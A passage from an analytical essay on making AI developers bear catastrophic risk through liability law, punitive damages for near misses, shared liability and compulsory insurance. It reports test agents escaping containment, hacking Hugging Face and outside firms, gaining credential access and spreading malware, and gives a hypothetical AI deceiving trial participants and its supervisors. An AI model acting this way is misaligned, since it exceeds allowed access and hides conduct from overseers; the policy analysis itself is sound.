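The shareholders prefer the safe assets when the charter's value, F, is more than 12. With a charter worth 15, they get 23 from the safe assets and 21.5 from the gamble. If new competitors cut the charter's value to 10, the shareholders get 18 from the safe assets and 19 from the gamble, so they would switch to the gamble even though deposit insurance has not changed.

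Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, used this idea to explain why major problems appeared only in the early 1980s, even though American deposit insurance had charged a fixed rate, which rewarded risk-taking, for about fifty years. Keeley hypothesized that growing competition had reduced the value of bank charters, and that banks responded by taking more risk and holding less capital.

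He studied 85 large American bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986. He estimated the value of each company's charter from the ratio of the market value of its assets to their recorded value. He could not observe the market value of the assets, so he added the market value of the company's shares to the recorded value of its debts. A high ratio suggests that investors expect profits beyond what the recorded assets would normally earn.

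Banks with higher ratios held more capital, measured at market prices. They also paid lower interest on large certificates of deposit, which were too large to be fully insured, so depositors evidently thought these banks were safer. The interest rates are stronger evidence than the capital levels, because a high share price raises both the charter measure and the capital measure. But good management could make a bank both valuable and safe, so the pattern does not prove that a valuable charter made banks more cautious.

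Later studies found the same relationship, but it weakened over time. *Banks with Something to Lose* (Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan, 1996) used balance sheets and share returns from 1986 to 1994 and found that banks with high franchise value held more capital and had less risky portfolios. *Market-to-Book, Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking* (Furlong and Kwan, 2005) covered 1986 to 2003 and found that charter value restrained risk less in the later part of the period than in the earlier part, even though the average charter had become much more valuable.

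Furlong and Kwan offered the reassuring explanation that higher capital and closer scrutiny by lenders had already reduced banks' reasons to gamble, so charter value had less effect on their risk-taking. The financial crisis began four years after their data ended. They also noted that large banks might be worth more partly because investors expected the government to rescue them. That part of a bank's value gives its owners no reason for caution, and may even come from the risks they expect someone else to cover. If investors came to believe that the government would never let a leading AI developer fail, some of its market value would likewise give its owners no reason for caution.

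The comparison between banks and AI developers is weaker than a trillion-dollar valuation suggests. In Keeley's account, banks were careful because limits on competition protected their profits, and they became less careful as competition increased. AI developers have enormous market values, but they are competing fiercely for the profits on which those values are based.

### What bank executives lost in 2008

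Before the crisis, many bank executives also held fortunes in their own banks' shares. If personal wealth at risk were enough, the banks whose chief executives had the most to lose should have done better.

Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2011), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, tested this on nearly a hundred large American banks. They compared the shares and options that chief executives held at the end of 2006 with the banks' performance in the crisis, including share returns from July 2007 to December 2008. They found no evidence that banks did better when their chief executives' interests were more closely aligned with shareholders', and some evidence that they did worse. The executives had not sold their shares ahead of the crash. Their mean loss was about $30 million, and their median loss was about $5 million.

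In *The Wages of Failure*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) examined how much money the top five executives at each of two investment banks, Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, took out between 2000 and the banks' collapse in 2008. Through cash bonuses and share sales, Bear Stearns' five received about $1.4 billion and Lehman's about $1 billion. Each team took out more than its shares had been worth at the start of the period. The executives' remaining shares lost nearly all their value, but they still came out well ahead over the whole period.

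Both findings can be true, because an executive can take out a fortune over eight years and still lose another at the end. The researchers disagree about motive. Fahlenbrach and Stulz reasoned that chief executives would have sold their shares if they had foreseen the disaster, so the executives probably believed the risks were good for shareholders. Bebchuk and his colleagues argued that executives have a reason to take excessive risks if they keep the proceeds of good years even when later losses wipe out the gains. They did not claim to have shown that this reason drove the decisions at Bear Stearns and Lehman. Both of those firms collapsed, which makes them an unusual sample, so Fahlenbrach and Stulz's results are better evidence about banks in general.

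On either interpretation, large shareholdings were not enough. If the executives sincerely misjudged the risk, having more of their own money at stake did not correct the mistake. If they cared mainly about what they could cash in early, their stake in the bank's survival was smaller than it looked. Anthropic's founders and staff could now cash in early more easily too, because a stock-market listing lets them sell shares once any restrictions on early sales expire.

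### Upside, delay and optimism

The risk of losing a developer's full market value may not make its owners cautious, because they keep all the gains from a risky decision and bear only part of the harm. Suppose a developer worth $1.3 trillion could raise its value by 5% by releasing a model early, with a 1% chance of a $16 trillion disaster that would also destroy the company. Early release would raise the owners' expected wealth by about $51 billion but cause $160 billion in expected harm. The owners would gain on average as long as the chance of disaster was below about 4.8%.

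A higher market value makes a developer's owners more willing to buy a safety measure with a fixed price, but it may not make them more willing to wait when they face competition. Suppose a delay would cost the developer 1% of its value as customers moved to rivals. The delay is worthwhile for the owners only if it cuts the chance of losing the company by more than one percentage point. This is true whether the company is worth $10 billion or $1 trillion, because the losses from waiting and from a disaster both grow in proportion to its value.

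For a developer worth $1.3 trillion, that delay would cost $13 billion. If the delay cut the chance of a $16 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points, it would reduce the owners' expected loss by only $1.3 billion, but the expected harm by $16 billion. Much of the developer's $13 billion would go to its competitors, so society would lose less from the delay than the developer would.

Trout thinks that for many AI startups, falling behind is a more immediate threat to survival than a rare accident. In Evans and Gilpatric's model, a firm in this position takes even less care than the basic judgment-proof model predicts. Trout cites reports from 2024 and 2025 that leading developers had rushed tests for dangerous abilities or run them only after releasing their AI models.

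Optimism can also undo the effect of a large stake. The $1 billion safety measure that halves a 1% chance of disaster is worth $6.5 billion to a developer with $1.3 trillion at stake. If the founder believes the chance is only 0.1%, the measure seems worth only $650 million, so the founder turns it down. Underestimating the risk tenfold has the same effect on this decision as having a tenth as much to lose.

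Competition may favor developers that underestimate the danger. Trout argues that the developer willing to build the most powerful system fastest is likely to be the one that underestimates it most. Companies soon learn about frequent accidents from experience, but they may not get a second chance after a catastrophe.

Trout cites Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of human civilization, which does not fit the usual picture of an overconfident founder. But Amodei also thinks developers can make the risks "very small" if they make the right choices. Trout describes a form of optimism in which people judge the average risk correctly but believe their own is lower. Amodei may be right that Anthropic is safer than average. His large personal stake gives him a reason to check, but a founder with the same stake could be wrong and feel just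 as sure.

### What developers did in 2026

Both sides can cite events from 2026. Anthropic's original safety framework, published in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. In November the organizers of a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" cited that decision, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The statement did not stop the sale. Anthropic's shares began trading the day after it appeared, following what Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, called the largest initial public offering on record.

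In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful behavior, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). From September 20 to October 1, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The incident was a near miss, meaning it did limited harm but could have done far more. Training resumed without live internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The September pause is good evidence that a developer will interrupt its most valuable work after a danger has caused an incident, but weaker evidence that it will do so when the danger is only an estimate in a risk report.

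Anthropic's delay in November is better evidence on that point. Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security protecting its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects that included alignment, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

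Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, the delay would use up almost half its lead. Anthropic was evidently willing to bear a real commercial cost for safety, which is more than a simple model of a race would predict.

The effect on the danger itself looks much smaller. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, and its rivals have not agreed to wait. The estimate leaves out any benefit from better security and alignment, the delay's stated purpose, but it shows that one company slowing down alone can postpone those capabilities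 only briefly.

It is also hard to know why Anthropic waited. Its owners' financial stake may have mattered, but its leaders' convictions or their expectation of stricter regulation may have too. The company announced the delay less than two weeks after its shares began trading, when it had plenty of cash and less need to impress new investors. If a rival pulls ahead, it can still change its mind, as it did about its pause commitments in February.

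## The view that liability law can be made to reach catastrophic risk

A developer can't drop a court-ordered debt the way it can drop a voluntary commitment. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University in New York, wants to use liability to reduce catastrophic risk. Under his proposal, developers would pay for the harm their AI systems cause even if they had been careful. If an accident showed that something far worse could easily have happened, they would pay for that risk too.

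### Charging for the near miss

Under ordinary American law, someone harmed by an AI system usually has to prove negligence. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts define negligence too narrowly. When a driver hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the danger. Similarly, a developer that ran all the standard tests would probably escape liability if a criminal got around its safeguards, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were weak.

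Weil would instead apply the rule for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. People who do these things are strictly liable for the resulting injuries. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, also favors strict liability, partly because AI's creators admit that they don't know what it can do.

Strict liability alone does little about the largest harms, because a judgment-proof firm ignores damages it could never pay. Weil proposes collecting the money earlier, after a near miss that the developer can survive. The court would add punitive damages to the victim's compensation to cover the expected cost of the catastrophe that didn't happen.

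Suppose that releasing a model carries a one-in-a-million chance of a $10 trillion harm. The expected harm is $10 million, but no court could collect $10 trillion afterwards. Suppose the release also has a 1% chance of causing a smaller, related accident that reaches court. If that case carries $1 billion in extra damages, the developer expects to pay 1% of $1 billion, which is the missing $10 million. In general:

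extra damages per case = (chance of catastrophe × harm) ÷ expected number of near misses that reach court

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. The court finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. Divided among the hundred victims, this gives each $20 million in punitive damages.

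With these numbers, the company pays for the full risk only if a lawsuit of this kind was certain. If the chance of such a suit had been one in ten, the company would have expected to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. The court would have to award $20 billion to bring that expected payment up to $2 billion.

Weil's full formula, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, can make that correction. A victim's punitive damages are:

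S = N × (C_P ÷ C_T) × (E_P ÷ E_A)

N is the expected harm for which no court could collect damages, C_P is the victim's compensation, and C_T is all the collectable harm that the developer could have expected to cause. E_P measures how far precautions against this victim's injury would also have reduced the catastrophic risk, and E_A is the average of E_P across all collectable harms. E_P would be high for an injury caused by an agent that deceives its supervisors and low for one caused by a chatbot that misquotes an air fare. However, Weil also writes that estimating C_T means working out how much harm the system actually did. A court that used the actual figure would charge the developer too little whenever near misses were unlikely.

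If courts use the expected figure, a developer gains little by preventing only the near misses. Suppose the developer in the first example halves the chance of a near miss, from 1% to 0.5%, without making the catastrophe any less likely. It would then owe $2 billion per case instead of $1 billion, so it would still expect to pay $10 million. It can lower that expected payment only by reducing the catastrophic risk or eliminating near misses altogether.

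### Disasters without a warning

The damages for a near miss can also be more than a developer can pay. A 1% chance of a $2 trillion harm is an expected loss of $20 billion. If near misses are ten times as likely as the disaster, the damages for each must be $200 billion to cover that loss, which a developer with $250 billion could just afford. If they are only twice as likely, the damages for each must be $1 trillion, and the developer is again judgment-proof.

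Weil accepts this limit. With 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, he writes, punitive damages can cover a harm 1,000 times as large as the most that anyone could insure. With only ten, they probably can't deter the most extreme risks. For a developer that can pay $250 billion, the limits are:

| Near misses in court per catastrophe | Largest harm that the damages can cover |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | $250 trillion |
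| 100 | $25 trillion |
| 10 | $2.5 trillion |
| 1 | $250 billion |

A disaster as costly as Covid-19 was for the United States, at $16 trillion, would need 64 near misses.

The limit also gives developers a reason to suppress near misses that would serve as warnings. Suppose the developer with a 1% chance of causing a $2 trillion harm cuts the chance of a near miss from 10% to 1%, but leaves the chance of disaster unchanged. Damages for each near miss should now be $2 trillion, but victims can collect only $250 billion, so the developer's expected payment falls from $20 billion to $2.5 billion.

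In a discussion below his article *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil acknowledges that companies might eliminate warning shots without doing much to reduce the catastrophic risk. He would give heavy weight to how closely each injury is related to that risk. This would discourage developers from fixing only superficial problems, but it couldn't make a bankrupt company pay more.

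The number of near misses probably depends on the kind of disaster. Badly contained agents may escape many times before one does serious damage. A terrorist who makes a pathogen with a model's help might succeed at the first attempt. An AI system hiding its aims could avoid small offenses until it had a chance at a large one. If near misses turn out to be unlikely, Weil would consider requiring government approval before a model's release, as for new drugs.

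### Strict liability or negligence

Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, defends negligence liability in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), arguing that courts can already treat the release of a dangerous product as careless in itself. In 2014, for example, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. If a model plainly malfunctions, for instance by stealing, Ramakrishnan would let the jury infer negligence without further proof.

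He also doubts that courts could determine which AI models are abnormally dangerous. A model that can carry out a whole cyberattack by itself might qualify, but it is less clear whether one that only finds flaws in complicated code would. Defenders also need to find those flaws, and strict liability makes a developer pay for harm without giving it credit for benefits to others. Weil would reward those benefits with subsidies instead of excusing developers from paying for harm.

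Ramakrishnan and Weil disagree most sharply about harms that would bankrupt the developer. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. The safer way has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and the more profitable way has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, the developer loses everything in either disaster, so it chooses the larger profit. Under negligence, a jury might excuse the developer if it had chosen the safer release. This is a good objection to strict liability alone, but Weil's punitive damages would also favor the safer release, because the developer would pay five times as much for near misses under the more dangerous one.

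Another of Ramakrishnan's examples shows how little negligence can do if a developer has few assets. The developer has $5 billion and could cause $200 billion of harm. It can choose among three safety programs:

| Safety program | Cost | Remaining chance of harm | Cost plus expected harm to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion |
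| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $0.40 billion |

Ramakrishnan says that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the two better programs. If a court would treat anything less than the comprehensive program as negligent, a developer with the basic program would spend $10 million and expect to lose another $50 million in damages, which is far cheaper than spending $200 million to avoid liability. The developer would buy the advanced program if the court required no more than that, but the comprehensive program would pay off only with more than $30 billion at stake.

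### Estimating a disaster that did not happen

To set Weil's punitive damages, a court would need to know how likely the catastrophe was. In the $10 trillion example, suppose one expert puts the chance at one in 100,000 and another at one in 10 million. The punitive damages would be $10 billion on the first estimate and $100 million on the second, and the court would have no record of past AI catastrophes to check either estimate against.

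Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on such an estimate, at least implicitly. Regulators must make theirs before anything goes wrong, while a jury can see how a particular system failed. He suggests that specialists test each possible route to catastrophe. They would estimate the chance that the system is capable of following it, and then the chance that a capable system would do so.

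But Weil also says that the jury should not raise its estimate just because an accident happened. It has to decide what a reasonable developer would have estimated beforehand. Under that rule, the accident can show experts where to look, but it helps the jury estimate the probability less than his first argument suggests. Jurors who have just heard how an AI system deceived sick people may also find the rule hard to follow.

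A developer's own risk assessment would be important evidence. If it had used internal tests to estimate the chance of catastrophe at one in 100,000, the victims' lawyers would show the jury that estimate. This resembles the problem with bank capital, because a firm that reports more risk pays more. Ramakrishnan warns that liability discourages companies from testing for dangers and from investigating or disclosing those they find. Records of a danger can help prove that the product caused the injury and that the company knew about the risk. Strict liability would solve only part of this problem, because evidence of the company's knowledge could still increase punitive damages.

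Schwarcz and Wolff describe similar behavior after cyberattacks. The lawyers whom insurers supply to oversee an investigation sometimes don't want anyone to record which safeguards were in place, in case the information comes out in a lawsuit.

Weil's standard offers some protection against deliberate ignorance. It covers what the developer knew and what it should reasonably have known, so a jury could penalize a company for skipping a standard test. The victims would still have to show what the test would have found, which is hardest for new dangers because they have no standard test.

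### What courts can prove and award

Victims must also prove that the developer's system caused their injury. Weil expects AI harms to be easier to trace than climate damage, but he accepts that some chains of events are too indirect for liability. If Meta published a powerful model and rivals rushed out a dangerous one in response, the rivals' victims could not sue Meta. Victims may also be unable to establish which AI tool an attacker used.

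Even when a plaintiff proves causation, American courts currently award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. Weil knows of no precedent for calculating them from a catastrophe that never happened. Legislatures could change these rules, but they can't remove constitutional limits.

In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that punitive damages would rarely be valid if they were ten or more times the victim's compensation. In Weil's clinical trial, the victims would receive punitive damages of 200 times their compensation. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people outside the case, a group that would include nearly everyone whom a hypothetical catastrophe might kill.

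Weil notes that some precedents support punitive damages many times larger than compensation. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation, and the plurality considered how much harm the defendant's scheme could have done. But the defendant had acted in bad faith, and the potential loss was a few million dollars. Only a bold court would extend this reasoning to a careful developer and a $10 trillion loss.

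Courts are also slow, and AI models may change several times before an appeal ends. Weil answers that developers respond to the liability they expect, so a legislature could influence them by setting clear rules before the first case. He would also require developers to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous abilities, so that overconfident developers face a cost as soon as they deploy such a model.

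### Making rivals pay

Another proposal, from Friedman's *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025), is that if a developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest.

Friedman takes the idea from insurance. American states require insurers to belong to guaranty associations. If a member becomes insolvent, the association pays its customers' claims, up to set limits, and collects the money from the surviving insurers. Friedman would divide an AI developer's unpaid damages among its rivals according to how risky each one was. A formula could estimate each rival's risk from the computing power it uses, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.

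Suppose five developers can each pay $250 billion, and one of them causes $2 trillion of harm. Under joint liability, victims would collect $1.25 trillion instead of $250 billion. If the harm were $16 trillion, they would collect only about 8% of it. Weil has made the same point about joint liability in general, saying that it raises the largest payable harm less than tenfold.

The effect on the developers' behavior could be more important. Suppose a $3 billion safety measure would halve one developer's 1% chance of causing the $2 trillion harm. That developer has only $250 billion at stake, so it values the measure at $1.25 billion and turns it down. Under shared liability, each of its four rivals would also gain $1.25 billion from the measure. Together the five companies value it at $6.25 billion, so they could all profit by splitting the cost.

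Friedman expects developers to respond by agreeing on safety practices, paying for outside audits and sharing tools that make models safer. They could also insure one another, as many large law firms do despite competing for clients. He argues that developers understand the technology better than regulators and can act faster.

The same example shows the free-rider problem. No company would pay $3 billion by itself, and each would prefer the other four to pay. Rivals also have no automatic right to inspect each other's models, and developers guard their methods closely. Friedman's formula does little to reward care, because a developer that trained the same model more safely might use the same computing power, earn the same revenue and so owe the same share. If the formula used developers' own risk estimates instead, developers would have a reason to keep those estimates low.

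Cooperation among developers could turn into collusion. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would satisfy antitrust law, which weighs an agreement's benefits against its damage to competition, and he suggests an explicit exemption to remove any doubt. Developers might abuse an exemption to raise prices or write safety standards that keep out new companies. They would also share an interest in defeating victims' claims, because the responsible developer's rivals would owe nothing unless a court first held that developer liable. The nuclear plant owners who pressed for a settlement after Three Mile Island had a similar reason to keep damaging facts out of court.

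Friedman's main protection against moral hazard is that rivals would pay only after the responsible company had used up its own money, so its owners would still lose everything. But he would consider an exception for a company whose failure could set back safety research or hand its technology to less careful owners. A developer that expected such treatment would be like a bank that is too big to fail, with its rivals paying for the rescue.

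State laws limit how much a guaranty association can charge each insurer in a year, so that one insurer's failure does not bring down the others. Without a similar limit for AI developers, a single AI catastrophe could bankrupt every leading developer, but a limit would deprive victims of much of the extra money.

### The law in December 2026

In 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have given California a stronger liability law. For a first violation that caused serious harm, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to $100 million for a model that took $1 billion of computing. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million. Its sponsor, Scott Wiener, said it focused more on transparency and less on liability than SB 1047.

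Victims can still sue under ordinary tort law. Since January 2026, a California statute has prevented defendants from escaping liability by arguing that their AI acted autonomously, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The statute does not relieve victims of proving their case.

The European Union has gone further for ordinary injuries. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 9, 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. People can claim for death, injury, and damage to property or personal data without proving negligence. If technical complexity makes proof too difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. But companies can't claim under the directive, and it provides no punitive damages for near misses. A developer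 can also usually escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, and this defense may cover some of the most worrying AI failures.

A separate AI Liability Directive would have made fault-based claims easier to prove. The European Commission abandoned it in early 2025 (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, *Catastrophic Liability*, 2025).

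Members of the US Congress have proposed both widening and narrowing liability. The AI LEAD Act, a bipartisan Senate bill of 2025, would let people sue AI developers under federal product liability law. The RISE Act, another Senate bill of that year, would protect developers from some suits over tools used by professionals such as doctors, if the developers disclosed enough about the tools. Neither bill would make developers pay for a catastrophe that nearly happened. Congress also considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Weil (2025) opposed the ban in *The Case for AI Liability*. The Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1.

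A 2026 Illinois bill, SB 3444, took almost the opposite approach to Weil's. It proposed to protect frontier developers from liability for mass deaths and similar disasters if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer could therefore be protected even if its report had carelessly understated the risk.

### The break-ins of 2026

The 2026 break-ins are near misses that courts could consider. In July, hundreds of agents running on test versions of OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. OpenAI learned of the attack days later, when Hugging Face told it.

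On September 29, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law. It asked the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI called the suit completely without merit.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI on November 16, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and misleading people about its testing. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the complaint describes more than 80 occasions when OpenAI lost control of its agents during testing. In one case, agents gained administrator access to the system that stores OpenAI's own passwords and keys. OpenAI says the state has singled it out for a problem that every major lab faces.

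The state wants an injunction, the surrender of improper gains and a fine of $2,500 for each violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the fines would total $200,000. A court could instead count each misled user as a violation, and a million such users would bring the fines to $2.5 billion. Either way, the total would depend on how many violations the court counted, not on how much worse the attack could have been.

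Weil's formula would produce a much larger charge. Suppose OpenAI's testing had a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a $2 trillion disaster, an expected harm of $200 million. If OpenAI could have expected 80 related near misses to reach court, the charge for each would be $2.5 million, or 1,000 times the fine for a single violation. If it could have expected only two, the charge for each would be $100 million.

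Weil's proposal depends on near misses being much more common than catastrophes, so the large number of incidents counts in its favor. But escapes during cybersecurity tests are weak evidence of how many warnings would come before an engineered pandemic. It is also unclear how many incidents could lead to damages claims, because many victims suffer little measurable loss. A nonprofit and a state, not the company that the agents attacked, filed the two suits against OpenAI.

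Anthropic's break-ins show another difficulty. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found that its models had broken into three outside organizations. Two of the three had not noticed (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). One model uploaded malware that ran on 15 systems before it was removed (Horne, 2026, *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests*). By early September, Anthropic had disclosed a fourth break-in. It has also warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*).

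The two organizations could not have sued over intrusions they didn't know about. If each discovery had exposed Anthropic to $1 billion in punitive damages, the company would have had a strong financial reason not to search its records. A legislature could reduce the damages for near misses that a developer finds and reports itself, and increase them for those it hides. But if developers reported most of their near misses, total damages would fall short of the expected harm unless courts caught and punished enough of the unreported ones.

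## The view that developers should secure the loss in advance

A developer that owes damages pays them after the accident, out of whatever money it has left. The law could instead require the developer to secure the money before it deploys a model. This is called financial assurance, and it includes insurance, bonds, trust funds and any other guarantee from which victims can collect even if the developer is bankrupt. Most American states already require something similar from drivers, and federal law requires it from the owners of nuclear plants.

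Supporters also expect financial assurance to make developers assess their own risk more honestly. An insurer that covers AI accidents loses money if the developer's risk estimate is too low, so it has a reason to check the estimate before selling the policy.

In *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) compares insurers with private auditors. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, would make the largest developers hire government-licensed auditors. Weil expects developers to shop for the most lenient auditor, as issuers of securities shopped for credit ratings before 2008. A lenient insurer, by contrast, would have to pay claims. He points out that fire insurers backed the testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories in 1894, because they lost money when faulty wiring burned buildings down.

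Weil accepts that this works only for losses an insurer could pay. A $16 trillion claim would bankrupt any insurer, so the premium would hardly reflect the risk of a disaster that large. For such risks he would keep public oversight, and he would make insurers disclose their risk assessments and answer in court for false ones.

### Required assets and required insurance

A government can require a firm to hold a minimum amount of assets or to buy liability insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, compares these rules for people who might cause more harm than they could pay for. In his model, the state can see what people own but not how careful they are.

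An asset requirement doesn't change the behavior of anyone who meets it. It keeps out the people with the least to lose, who would take the least care and would often go ahead when they shouldn't, but it also excludes some people whose activity would be worth the risk. Shavell finds that the best requirement is always lower than the possible harm, because people whose assets almost cover the harm already behave nearly as they should, and excluding them does more damage than good. If only firms with $100 billion could train the most dangerous AI models, the rule would shut out startups without making Anthropic any more careful.

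Compulsory insurance can give people more reason to reduce risk. In one of Shavell's examples, a person with $100,000 has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, this person expects to lose $1,000. If the law requires $500,000 of coverage, the premium is $5,000. If the insurer can observe care and adjust the premium to match, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves $500 in premiums, while an uninsured person would save only $100 in expected losses. When insurers can adjust premiums this way, the best insurance requirement always does better than the best asset requirement.

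As Shavell warned in 1986, insurance can make people less careful if the insurer can't observe how careful they are. Part of this is ordinary moral hazard, but the premium also leaves people whom an accident would bankrupt anyway with less to lose, and so with less reason to take care. For example, someone who owns $200,000 and pays a $30,000 premium has only $170,000 left to lose.

A small premium can be enough to change a decision. In another of Shavell's examples, people who own 50 can spend 2.49 on a precaution that cuts the chance of a harm of 100 from 15% to 10%. The precaution reduces their expected loss by 5% of 50, or 2.5, so they take it. Once they have paid a premium of more than 0.2, it is no longer worth the cost. An asset requirement of 50 works better here. It keeps out people who own only 20, who would never take the precaution, and doesn't weaken anyone else's care. (This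 effect would be tiny for the richest AI developers. A $200 million premium would reduce what a company with $250 billion has to lose by less than 0.1%.)

Insurance can still be the better rule if care makes little difference to the risk. Suppose an activity has a 10% chance of causing a harm of 100, however careful people are. Full insurance costs 10, which deters people who would gain 5 from the activity but not those who would gain 15. An asset requirement would have to be 50 to deter the same people, and it would exclude anyone with assets below 50, including those who would gain 15.

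Firms can usually borrow against future profits to pay a premium. Shavell therefore favors requiring firms that endanger strangers to carry full coverage, provided that insurers can observe how much care the firms take. He thinks such requirements tend to do harm if the only people at risk are the firm's customers, who will pay more for a safer product. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would be strangers to the developer.

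In Shavell's model, care makes accidents less likely. Kim and Koh, in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, study care that makes accidents smaller, and find that the best policy may be to ban judgment-proof people from the activity. As in Ramakrishnan's example, a firm that would lose everything either way saves nothing by making the disaster smaller. Many AI safeguards, such as isolating a model during tests or being able to shut it down quickly, work by limiting the size of an accident.

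An insurer could partly observe how careful a developer is. It could run its own attacks on a model to test the safeguards, which costs much less than stress-testing a reactor. Predicting whether the developer will cut corners six months later, when a rival releases something better, would be harder.

### Who holds the money and who loses it

Each form of financial assurance gives a different party a reason to watch the developer:

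| Instrument | Who holds the money before an accident | Who loses it | Who has a financial reason to monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability insurance | The insurer | The insurer, after the developer pays any deductible | The insurer |
| Surety bond | The surety company | The developer, or the surety if the developer can't repay it | The surety, which cares mainly about solvency |
| Letter of credit | A bank | The developer, or the bank if the developer can't repay it | The bank, which cares mainly about solvency |
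| Trust fund | A trustee | The developer | Nobody outside the developer |
| Catastrophe bond | A company set up to hold it | Investors | Investors, probably through a safety rating |
| Developers' mutual | The mutual | All the member developers | The other members |

A surety bond works more like a loan guarantee than like insurance. If a developer with a $1 billion bond fails to pay its victims, the surety company pays them up to $1 billion and then claims the money back from the developer. The surety loses money only if the developer can't repay it, so it may prefer a reckless developer with plenty of cash to a careful one with little.

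A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay when a named party, such as a regulator, presents certain documents. The bank then recovers the money from the developer. Victims can get paid sooner than under a surety bond, because the bank checks only the documents and doesn't investigate the claim.

With a trust fund, the developer hands over its own cash or securities. It can no longer spend them on computing power or pay them out to shareholders, and other creditors can't normally take them if it goes bankrupt. Accident victims would therefore not have to compete with suppliers for what a failed developer has left. But as with Shavell's asset requirement, no outsider stands to lose money if the developer's risk estimate is wrong.

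A catastrophe bond brings in outside investors to cover the loss. Insurers already use these bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes, and Reti and Weil (2026) propose them for AI in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*. The developer sets up a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to hold the money investors pay for the bond. The vehicle keeps this money in safe assets as collateral, so the investors can't fail to pay later. Every year, the developer pays them a coupon, which serves as the insurance premium. If a specified disaster happens, the vehicle releases the collateral to pay for the harm, and the investors lose it. Otherwise they get their money back when the bond matures.

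Reti and Weil assume that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money in an average year and would want another 8% to 12% for taking the risk, so the coupon would be 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds would raise $350 million to $500 million. The larger amount is only half of California's $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe, and 0.025% of a $2 trillion harm. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to $3–5 billion within years.

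Part of the coupon would depend on an independent index of each developer's safety practices. This would be a weak incentive at the initial size. A developer with $100 million of coverage would save $4 million a year if it improved its rating enough to cut its coupon from 14% to 10%.

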